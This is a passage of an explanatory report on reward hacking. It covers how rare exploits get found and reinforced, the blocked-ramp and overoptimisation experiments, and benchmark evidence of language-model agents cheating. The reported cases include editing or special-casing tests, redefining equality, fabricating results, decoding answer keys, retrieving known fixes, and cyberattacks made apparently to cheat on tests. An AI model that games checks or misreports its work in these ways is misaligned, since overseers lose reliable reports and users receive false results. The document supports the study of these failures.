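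Some forms of strong optimisation make an exploit easier to see. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose every honest answer scores 0.7 and the model tries the exploit in 1 percent of its answers. The exploit works half the time, and scores 1 when it does. Each answer then has a 0.5 percent chance of being a successful exploit, which beats every honest answer. With 100 answers, the system picks a successful exploit 39 percent of the time, even though q is only 0.5.

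Best-of-n selects individual results after scoring them, while the switching model compares average scores. A developer could use best-of-n to search deliberately for exploits. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that its success at finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces that exploit and how many answers the system draws.

There is also evidence of gradual change. *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* cites experiments in which exploitation of a learned reward model followed smooth scaling laws as optimisation increased. A learned reward model may have many small errors rather than the one large exploit in the switching model, so a system that exploits those errors one after another could get worse gradually.

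### Discovery and reinforcement

A system may fail to use a profitable exploit simply because it has never tried it. If the exploit turns up in one attempt per million on average, the chance of finding it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding an exploit, the chance of finding it at least once is about 1 percent in 10,000 attempts and 63 percent in a million. Skalse and colleagues mention an example from a standard simulation in which a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learns to run. Better optimisation produced a cartwheeling movement that outscored earlier methods by so much that it broke the simulator.

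Once a system has found an exploit, reward makes the system use it more often. Suppose each training update multiplies the exploit's odds by 1.1, where the odds are its probability divided by the probability of everything else.

| Updates | Exploit's share of attempts |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 48 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 97 | 1 percent |
| 145 | 50 percent |
| 193 | 99 percent |

The odds of the exploit grow at the same rate throughout, but on an ordinary plot its share of attempts looks flat for about 100 updates and then rises steeply. A test with 1,000 attempts at each checkpoint would probably first catch the exploit at about update 73, leaving another 72 updates before it made up half of all attempts.

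Assuming a constant multiplier may make the change look more gradual than it is. Hennes and colleagues show that under the ordinary policy-gradient rule, a common form of reinforcement learning, an action's growth rate also depends on how common the action already is. An exploit with the same advantage in reward would then take about 5 million updates on average to reach 1 percent, but only about 1,100 more to reach 99 percent.

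Anything that raises the starting probability removes much of the delay. In the illustration, starting at a probability of 1 percent skips the first 97 updates. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that models learned to cheat when just 1 percent of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and that the cheating resurfaced during later reinforcement learning.

#### Predicting which exploit takes over

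*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this mechanism in a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model learned to solve mathematics problems while another language model judged each answer by comparing it with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, like an answer consisting only of an opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each of 14 known tricks before training and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by 256, the number of answers the model gave in each training step. The result, which they call exposure, is the number of rewards the trick should earn per step at the start of training.

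On its own, the model used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. The researchers therefore added the tricks to the model's fine-tuning data in varying amounts. A trick took over in 12 of the 33 main runs with added tricks, and the first to take over was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted which trick would take over first in only 6 of those 12 runs. No trick took over in three comparison runs without added tricks.

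A trick took hold after earning between 234 and 804 rewards, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. At an exposure of 0.03, earning that many rewards at the initial rate would take about 8,000 to 27,000 steps. The runs lasted only 300 steps, so the clean results without added tricks are weak evidence about much longer training.

Lyu and colleagues also found that tricks took over only on hard problems. They used a training method that compares each answer with others to the same problem, and on a hard problem few of the others earn a reward. An accepted trick therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on training on a hard problem as on an easy one. Honest work also competes less with cheating on hard problems, as in Wu and Tang's experiment.

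#### The gradualist's reply

These results support the gradualist too, because the researchers predicted before reinforcement learning began which trick would take over. They also recorded predictions for six later runs, each with just two tricks in the fine-tuning data, and correctly named the trick and the range of steps in which it would take over. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose training problems that delayed the start of cheating by 96.6 percent.

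In a run as short as 300 steps, the first trick to take over has to be fairly common at the start. In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took over, and a trick must appear in at least 0.75 percent of answers to reach that level. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from the model on each set of problems, so a trick at that rate would appear in about 30 of them.

Longer training runs give rarer exploits time to take over. If an exploit must be rewarded 500 times to take over and training lasts 100,000 steps of the same size, one that appears in about 1 in 50,000 answers could eventually do so. A sample of 4,000 answers would have less than an 8 percent chance of including it.

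For still rarer behaviour, ordinary sampling provides almost no information. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes, it can't distinguish a probability of 10^(−10) from one of 10^(−20), because the behaviour doesn't appear in the samples in either case. If each update multiplied the probability by 1.1, the first would reach 1 percent after 193 updates and the second after 435.

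A tester who knows the exact wording of an exploit can find its probability without sampling. Jones and colleagues point out that a single pass through a language model gives the probability of a specific output, however small. But an exploit usually has many possible wordings, so the probability of one wording underestimates the total probability of the exploit.

Early measurements also cannot show everything that will happen later. In four runs, exposure before training correctly predicted that the more common of two tricks would take over first, but it did not predict that the other trick would later replace it in three of those runs. The judge accepted this other trick more often, but its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46.

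Reinforcement can even happen in one step if a system stores what it learns as text. Wahi describes a process that automatically revised a model's instructions. One revision made the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, and its pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, although the model was no more precise at identifying defects. Once adopted, such an instruction can affect every later task. People can read the new text, so a crude trick is easier to spot there than in changed parameters, but they may not foresee how a small edit will affect the model's behaviour.

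### Thresholds and new options in the world

The metric argument is about thresholds that researchers choose when they score a model, but some thresholds are part of the task itself. A program that controls access to a file either accepts a password or rejects it. An automatic grader may give a reward only if every test passes. Researchers can give partial credit in their own analysis for guessing most of a password, but the file stays locked and the system earns no reward.

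In the arithmetic experiments, the p^L curve described how exact-match scoring turned a smooth improvement into a steep one. The same formula gives the chance that an exploit requiring five steps in a row works. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole exploit succeeds 59 percent of the time, and at 95 percent per step, it succeeds 77 percent of the time. In the switching model, that five-point improvement per step is enough to take the exploit's success rate past 0.7 and bring the true score down to zero.

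#### How an all-or-nothing reward affects learning

Giving reward only at the end affects both how a system learns and how its progress looks. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) studies a simplified learner that makes a series of decisions. With the sparsest rewards, its expected reward stays flat at first and then jumps. A longer series lengthens the plateau, and a penalty for failure can shorten it by giving the learner useful feedback sooner.

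*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) analyses a learner that has to move a single number towards a target and gets a reward only when it is close. If d is the distance from the target, measured in multiples of the width of the rewarding region, the speed of learning is proportional to

d × exp(−d² / 2)

A learner that starts four widths from its target initially moves about 200 times more slowly than one that starts two widths away, but it speeds up greatly as it gets closer. If the target is an exploit, the learner may barely change for most of the training run and then learn the exploit rapidly near the end.

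#### When the options change

An exploit can also come within reach because a developer gives a system a new tool or permission. Suppose a model would succeed 95 percent of the time at overwriting a test file but has no permission to write files, so q is 0. If a developer grants the permission, q jumps straight to 0.95, although the model hasn't changed. Wahi argues that giving a system access to files should count as a change to its environment, even if it takes only a short edit to the instructions.

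Arbital's *Context disaster* calls this "more options, more problems". The best way to achieve a goal can be good when a system has few options and harmful when it has many. In its example, designers reward a system for making people smile. A weak system can do this only by being useful. A more capable one might give people drugs or use robotic fingers to stretch their mouths into smiles. The goal is the same in both cases, so good behaviour with few options is weak evidence about what the system will do with more.

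Other systems can also change the available options. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and within another 10 million, the hiders learned to move the ramps far away and lock them there.

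The researchers thought this would be the final stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulation let players push themselves even when they were not touching the ground. Nobody had changed the rules, and anyone who had stopped training after 300 million games would have missed this behavior.

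#### The gradualist's reply

The underlying skill can improve gradually even when the task has a threshold. For a five-step exploit, a tester can measure each step separately. If success per step rises from 80 to 85 and then to 90 percent, the tester can calculate that the exploit's overall success rate will pass 0.7 when each step succeeds about 93 percent of the time. Developers also know when they add a tool or a permission, so they can test the model with it first. Wu and Tang say that in their case it would have been simpler to remove the permission to edit the tests.

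Measuring each step requires knowing what the steps are. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the boxes moved during each game, and this distance rose slightly as the seekers learned to surf. But someone who had never thought of box surfing would have had little reason to connect the increase with a new way into the shelter.

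## What happened when agents trained on flawed objectives were made stronger?

Nobody had planted the flaw that the hide-and-seek players found. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine flawed objectives, trained agents of different strengths on each, and tracked both the flawed objective and the true one. On five of the nine, stronger agents did worse on the true objective than weaker ones. Four of those five declines were phase transitions, in which the true reward fell sharply.

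Later the same year, researchers at OpenAI optimised language models against flawed objectives and found smooth curves that they could extrapolate.

### Four environments and nine proxies

All four environments were simulations. The table gives one of the flawed proxies for each.

| Environment | True objective | Flawed proxy | True reward as agents got stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic, with a few self-driving cars among human drivers | Short commutes | High average speed | Fell sharply |
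| Pandemic, where the agent sets the level of restrictions | Low health, economic and political costs | The same, but ignoring political costs | Fell sharply |
| Blood glucose, where the agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient | Low cost of treatment | Low health risk | Fell without a phase transition |
| Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane | The game's score | Surviving for a long time while shooting little | Rose |

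Some of the other proxies included the right goals but gave too little weight to one of them, such as a penalty for changing lanes. Another measured speed only on the stretch of road near a merge.

Pan and colleagues made agents more capable in four ways:

- Model size. They used neural networks with more parameters.
- Training time. They trained the same network for more steps.
- Action resolution. They rounded the cars' accelerations less coarsely, so that the agent had finer control.
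- Observation noise. They tested more of the simulated population for infection, which gave the agent a more accurate picture of the pandemic.

More training raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward. Finer control lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More accurate observations also tended to lower the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy reward.

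### Blocked ramps and a stationary plane

In the traffic simulation, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Smaller networks drove the self-driving cars onto the highway. Larger networks stopped them on the ramp, blocking the cars behind them. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely, which raised the average speed even though the cars on the ramp stayed stopped.

An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the proxy. Suppose there are 40 cars on the highway and 4 on the ramp, and that merging slows them all to 20 metres per second. If the 4 cars stay still on the ramp and the other 40 travel at 30 metres per second, the average speed of all 44 is about 27 metres per second. That is more than a third higher, even though the average includes the stationary cars.

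The pandemic agents changed in a less obvious way. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but acting so early could be politically damaging, which the proxy didn't measure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent that, in the same simulation, keeps restrictions high even when few people are infected.

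Riverraid shows that a flawed proxy can work quite well. Larger networks flew more skilfully and shot less often, but they survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so their game scores rose. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the simulator kept running. They earned a high proxy reward by surviving without shooting, but did nothing the designers wanted. Anyone who looked only at the overall trend would have missed this.

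### Why a good correlation did not help

Pan and colleagues found that agents gamed some proxies even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated. A designer who checks only for that correlation could therefore miss a bad proxy.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain how this can happen. They measure the correlation under a base policy, such as a standard model of how people drive. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation is almost no help in predicting what happens if a car does.

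They also proved a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² measures how much more time the new policy spends in situations that the base policy seldom meets. Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy spends all its time in situations that make up 10 percent of the base policy's time. Then χ² is 9, and the true reward is sure to improve if the proxy gains more than 1.8 standard deviations. If those situations make up only 1 percent, χ² is 99 and the proxy has to gain about 6 standard deviations for the same guarantee. The theorem guarantees nothing if the new policy enters situations that never arise under the base policy. A correlation measured on weaker agents therefore offers little protection against a stronger agent that does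 something new.

### Detecting a changed policy

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect agents that had gone wrong. Each detector compared an unknown policy with a trusted one that people had judged acceptable. It measured how differently the two chose their actions and used the difference as the unknown policy's suspicion score.

They graded the detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad policy gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100 percent, and guessing scores 50 percent. Every detector they tried scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

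These figures are imprecise, because each task had only 10 to 23 policies and one of the researchers labelled them by hand. If ten policies split evenly into good and bad, the AUROC depends on 25 pairs, and a single misplaced policy can lower it by 20 points. The approach itself is also limited, because an agent that has actually become better at driving will act differently from the trusted one too. A large difference is therefore not enough to show that an agent is gaming the objective.

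### Can the metric argument explain the falls?

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look sudden. That explanation does not work well here, because the true rewards, such as commute time and treatment cost, are mostly continuous quantities with no pass mark to create a jump. The agents also visibly behaved differently after the change.

The choice of metric can still affect the size of a fall. A blocked car's commute gets longer for as long as the simulation runs, so a few blocked cars can dominate the average commute. If the researchers had counted the share of cars that reached their destination, they would still have found a fall, but a smaller one.

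Other features of the experiment could have made the changes look sharper than they were. Each environment had only a few, widely spaced network sizes, so a gradual change could have taken place entirely between two of them. There were also few runs. The share of runs that ended with a blocked ramp could have risen gradually while the most common result jumped, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments. Deng and colleagues similarly treat the onset of cheating in language models as a probability distribution, because cheating can begin at different times in repeated runs with the same setup.

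The researchers also made the proxies by hand to study gaming, so four phase transitions out of nine is not an estimate of how often they happen in practice. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) provide a rough comparison in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated thousands of small artificial worlds with random pairs of objectives, and increased how strongly the agent optimised the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. They varied the strength of optimisation rather than the agent's capability, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

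#### Later runs in the same simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the training in the traffic and pandemic simulations, with five random seeds for each. The traffic agents again learned to block the on-ramp. In traffic, the true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380 after training on the proxy. In the pandemic simulation, it fell from −12.3 to −29.6. Both drops were much larger than the differences between seeds.

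The exploits therefore do not depend on a lucky run. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not vary how capable the agents were, so their results can't show whether the exploits appear at a threshold. In the more recent *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a standard learning agent found two separate ways to exploit a sensor that reported how much it had cleaned, with no hint that either existed. This is good evidence that agents find such flaws unaided, but it also doesn't show how sharply the behaviour appears as agents improve. The evidence for sharp thresholds in these environments still comes mainly from the original experiment.

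### Smooth decline with a learned reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe the OpenAI experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Chatbot developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the chatbot against its scores. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and if the chatbot is optimised too strongly, its answers get worse while their scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

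Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the large reward model.

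They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model's behaviour had moved from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model gives every answer the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities change. With d for the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward R followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

for best-of-n selection, and

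R = d × (α − β × ln d)

for reinforcement learning. In both formulas α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation pulls it down.

Under the best-of-n formula, R peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. In both cases the true reward can fall a long way, but it falls smoothly, without a sudden drop.

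#### Why the curves could be extrapolated

The curve bends before it turns down. Suppose the true gain from best-of-n selection is 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.2 at d = 2. Only α = 1 and β = 0.2 fit these values, and they put the peak at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. Someone who stopped at d = 2 would have seen only improvement but could still predict the peak and the decline after it.

Gao and colleagues tested this kind of prediction. They chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is less of a leap than it sounds. The KL divergence for best-of-n is

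ln n − (n − 1) / n

which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. Taking square roots, d grows only from 2.4 to 3.2.

The constants also changed smoothly with the reward model's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α could stay fixed while β fell as the reward model grew. The researchers could therefore predict the peak for reward models of different sizes.

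Such regular behaviour makes sense if the proxy has many small errors. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus random noise of equal variance. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then raises the true score by half a point, on average, for each point gained on the proxy. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the true score still rises on average. For the true score to fall, the proxy must also be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. An answer can always be a little longer, so quality can decline gradually.

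The forecasts depend on measurements of the true reward, which are available here because another model supplies it. This is also a weakness, because if both reward models make the same error, an answer that exploits it will count as a real improvement.

### Extensions and the effect of model size

The smooth pattern has held up well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

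Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early part of the curve. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is about σ√(2 ln n) above average. Picking it produces a KL divergence K of roughly ln n, so the gain is about σ√(2K), which is proportional to d. They proved that the gain also has a ceiling set by the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy:

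gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true objective and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak true reward. A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape is less certain than the smoothness. The theorem explains the rise and the ceiling, but it does not predict how fast the true reward falls after the peak.

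The effect of making an agent stronger is less settled. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often did worse on the true objective. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and that the gap between proxy and true scores was about the same. They had expected the larger model to overoptimise sooner. However, they compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

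Later experiments disagree with each other:

- In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak AI grader checked medical answers against a list of criteria. Larger models gave better answers, but the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger graders rejected grew at a similar rate at every size.
- In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models gamed the objective less. Even so, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward still did so 11.9 percent of the time.
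- Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories that an AI judge would prefer, and used a larger judge as the true objective. When the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict, larger writers reached higher peaks but declined sooner. The 8-billion-parameter writer peaked near training step 130 and the 4-billion one near step 320. The two smallest peaked near the end of the run, which lasted about 460 steps.

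The story-writing result suggests that smooth curves could mislead someone who compares only model sizes. If every run had stopped at step 200, the three smaller models would still have been improving, while the largest would already have been getting worse. It might have looked as though something new had happened at 8 billion parameters, but training the smaller models for longer would have shown the same decline.

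### A continuum or a separate strategy

The two founding experiments don't contradict each other, partly because they varied different things. Gao and colleagues mostly varied the amount of optimisation and the quality of the proxy, while Pan and colleagues mostly varied the agent. The ways of gaming the objective also differed. An answer can be slightly too long or slightly too confident, and each small step earns a little more proxy reward. There may be no such gradual path from merging to blocking the ramp, because a car that hesitates and then merges still disrupts the traffic, and the full benefit comes only when nobody merges.

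Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric version of this idea. In a world with a limited number of situations and actions, the possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each corner is a policy that never chooses at random. An objective is a direction in this space, and the best policy for it is at a corner. As an agent optimises a proxy, it moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then turns and slides along it. The true reward can rise along one stretch and fall along the next, but it changes steadily, so gradual optimisation produces no jump. However, a small change in the proxy's direction can make a different corner the best one, which gives a fully optimised agent a very different policy.

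This geometry describes a fixed set of policies. A larger network may be able to represent policies that a smaller one can't, or its training may reach corners that the smaller one's training didn't. Comparing only finished agents of different sizes could then show a jump, as in the switching model, even if each agent changed gradually during training.

Averaging also helps explain why the reward-model curves are smooth. A chatbot answers many different questions, and an exploit may start to raise its reward at a different point for each one. The traffic agent faced the same ramp every time, so one change of strategy affected everything it did.

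A gradual decline in past experiments is therefore good evidence about further optimisation against the same kind of error, but much weaker evidence that a more capable agent won't find a separate strategy. Gao and colleagues had this reservation about their own curves because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model actively. They warned that such manipulation might bring "phase changes that break the trends". The blocked ramp also shows that an objective can favour an exploit that no agent has used yet. Anyone who had thought of it could have parked a car on the simulated ramp and checked the average speed before training even the smallest network.

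## Do more capable language models cheat more, and did the cheating build up gradually?

Language-model agents can write and run programs, edit files and search the web. Developers usually score their work with automatic tests, which an agent may be able to pass without doing the task.

Whether cheating is getting worse depends on whether one measures how often a model cheats (frequency), how elaborate its methods are (sophistication), or how much harm it does (severity). These need not change together. A model that edits a test file in 10 percent of its tasks cheats more often than one that breaks into a protected answer key in 1 percent, but the second model needs more skill and may do more damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for instance, found a clear trend in sophistication but mixed results on frequency.

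### More elaborate methods

Early systems mostly stumbled on exploits by trial and error. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post from 2025, argues that newer models often reason about how they will be scored and then take several steps to raise the score. In one example, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview rewrote the program to copy an existing model and add random noise to its parameters, which made it look fine-tuned. The post predicts that difficult exploits will become more common once models cross the capability thresholds needed to carry them out.

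Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, compared the methods of different models. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. They also told the models not to modify the tests. The models used four methods:

- They edited the tests anyway.
- They redefined "equals" so that a value counted as equal to whatever the test expected.
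- They counted how often the test called a function and returned a different answer each time.
- They wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer it wanted.

On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each cheating method in more than 14 percent of their successful cheating, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of theirs. All these models cheated at fairly similar overall rates, so measuring only how often they cheated would have missed this difference.

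The 2026 cases that MIRI collected go further. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to decode the answer key, succeeding twice and failing sixteen times. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In July, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests.

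These cases are weak evidence of a trend on their own, because people report the most striking ones and newer models have better tools and more time. But they show that models can now carry out exploits that need many correct steps. Failed attempts also matter for warning, because someone who looked only for stolen answers would have missed sixteen of the eighteen attempts Anthropic counted.

The sophistication of an exploit is hard to quantify. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort exploits into four levels by what they target: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the judge, and the environment, which includes tests and tools. They argue that models move up these levels as they become more capable. The levels help describe exploits but don't directly measure skill, since deleting a test file takes a single command but belongs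 to the highest level.

### Frequency across successive models

In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more. Claude models were an exception, with the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheating less than Sonnet 3.7. Cheating also varied with the type of task. When one expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 percent of short, self-contained problems but on 76 percent of harder tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software projects. It cheated on 54 percent of the SWE-bench tasks when two tests contradicted each other.

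The cheating rate in these experiments counts only successful attempts, so it depends on both how often a model tries to cheat and how often it succeeds. Suppose one model tries to cheat on 60 percent of tasks and succeeds half the time, while its successor tries on 40 percent and succeeds 90 percent of the time. The measured rate rises from 30 to 36 percent even though the successor tries less often.

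A model cannot pass *ImpossibleBench* honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly, such as cleaning data, analysing logs and speeding up programs. The models could also take shortcuts, such as reading a file of answers left near the task or inventing the results of a step they had skipped. Each task had a standard version and a hard version, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. The table shows eight of the models.

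| Model | Standard tasks solved | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

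The cheating rate rose steadily in OpenAI's models, but rose and then fell in Anthropic's. Capability on these tasks is a poor guide to how often a model will cheat. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the share of tasks solved and the cheating rate is only about 0.26, which could easily be chance with so few models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks (88.5 percent) and did not cheat on the standard version at all.

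OpenAI's earlier models showed a weaker form of the behaviour. GPT-4o cheated occasionally, mainly by finding leaked answers and exploiting weaknesses in how the grader read its output. When o1 and o3 cheated, they mainly skipped required steps and tampered with the evaluation. A developer would have learned from GPT-4o's results that models take shortcuts, but would have learned less about the kind that became common later.

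#### Retrieved answers in coding tests

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found a clearer rise between generations. SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that people have already fixed, so an agent with access to the web or the project's history can look up the fix. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit published in June 2026, Jain used an AI model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a version called SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

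Cursor then removed the project history and blocked nearly all web access. The next table shows three Claude models' scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, another version of the test, at their highest effort setting.

| Model | Normal access | Restricted access | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

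The score rose by almost 15 points over the three models with normal access but by only 6 with restricted access, so about 60 percent of the apparent improvement depended on the extra access. Some uses of that access may have been legitimate, such as reading documentation. OpenAI's models did not show the same growth. GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4.

The drop in a model's score when its access is restricted can greatly understate how often it looks up answers. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent with normal access. If 63 percent of those successes used a known fix, it retrieved the fix on about 55 of every 100 tasks. Restricting access lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could probably have solved about 40 of those 55 tasks itself.

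The small loss for Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't show that it never looked up answers. According to MIRI, METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, another programming benchmark. Someone who compared only its SWE-bench scores would have seen almost no warning of the frequent cheating visible in its MirrorCode attempts.

This also makes rapid progress on coding tests harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that the share of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks solved by leading models rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. Cursor's audit suggests that some of that rise may reflect better retrieval, though Opus 4.8 still solved 73 percent with restricted access.

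#### When stronger models seem to cheat less

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, got the opposite result with 30 large programming tasks. Agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not the tests that combined features. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query. The researchers defined the reward-hacking gap as

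gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their two pass rates was smaller. The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

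However, a gap can come from weak programming as well as cheating. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its features could not share information. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate gaming, and that most large gaps came from such failures. Stronger models would make fewer of these mistakes even if they cheated just as often. *SpecBench* is therefore weak evidence that stronger models cheat less, though it is good evidence that their programs meet the specification better.

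An advanced agent also cheated blatantly on the benchmark. OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to find the output for each visible test and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This fake compiler passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

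### Severity

Most of this cheating did little direct harm because it happened in tests, but the same behaviour could do much more harm in ordinary work. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy, but it submitted an empty model file and made up the accuracy figures. In a benchmark this spoils one result, but a company that relied on such a report could put the empty file into its product.

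MIRI describes a study in which Transluce, a research organisation, examined real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce judged nearly 2 percent of sessions to be severe, meaning flagrant or highly consequential. At that rate, a developer with 200 sessions a month would see about four severe cases. The study shows that the problem also occurs outside benchmarks, but a single survey cannot show whether the share is growing.

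The July 2026 attacks were far more severe than a false test result because they affected outside organisations, but they don't show that severe cheating has become common.

### Why the measurements disagree

Pan and colleagues could make an agent's network larger while keeping its training the same, but successive commercial models differ in much besides capability.

#### Training

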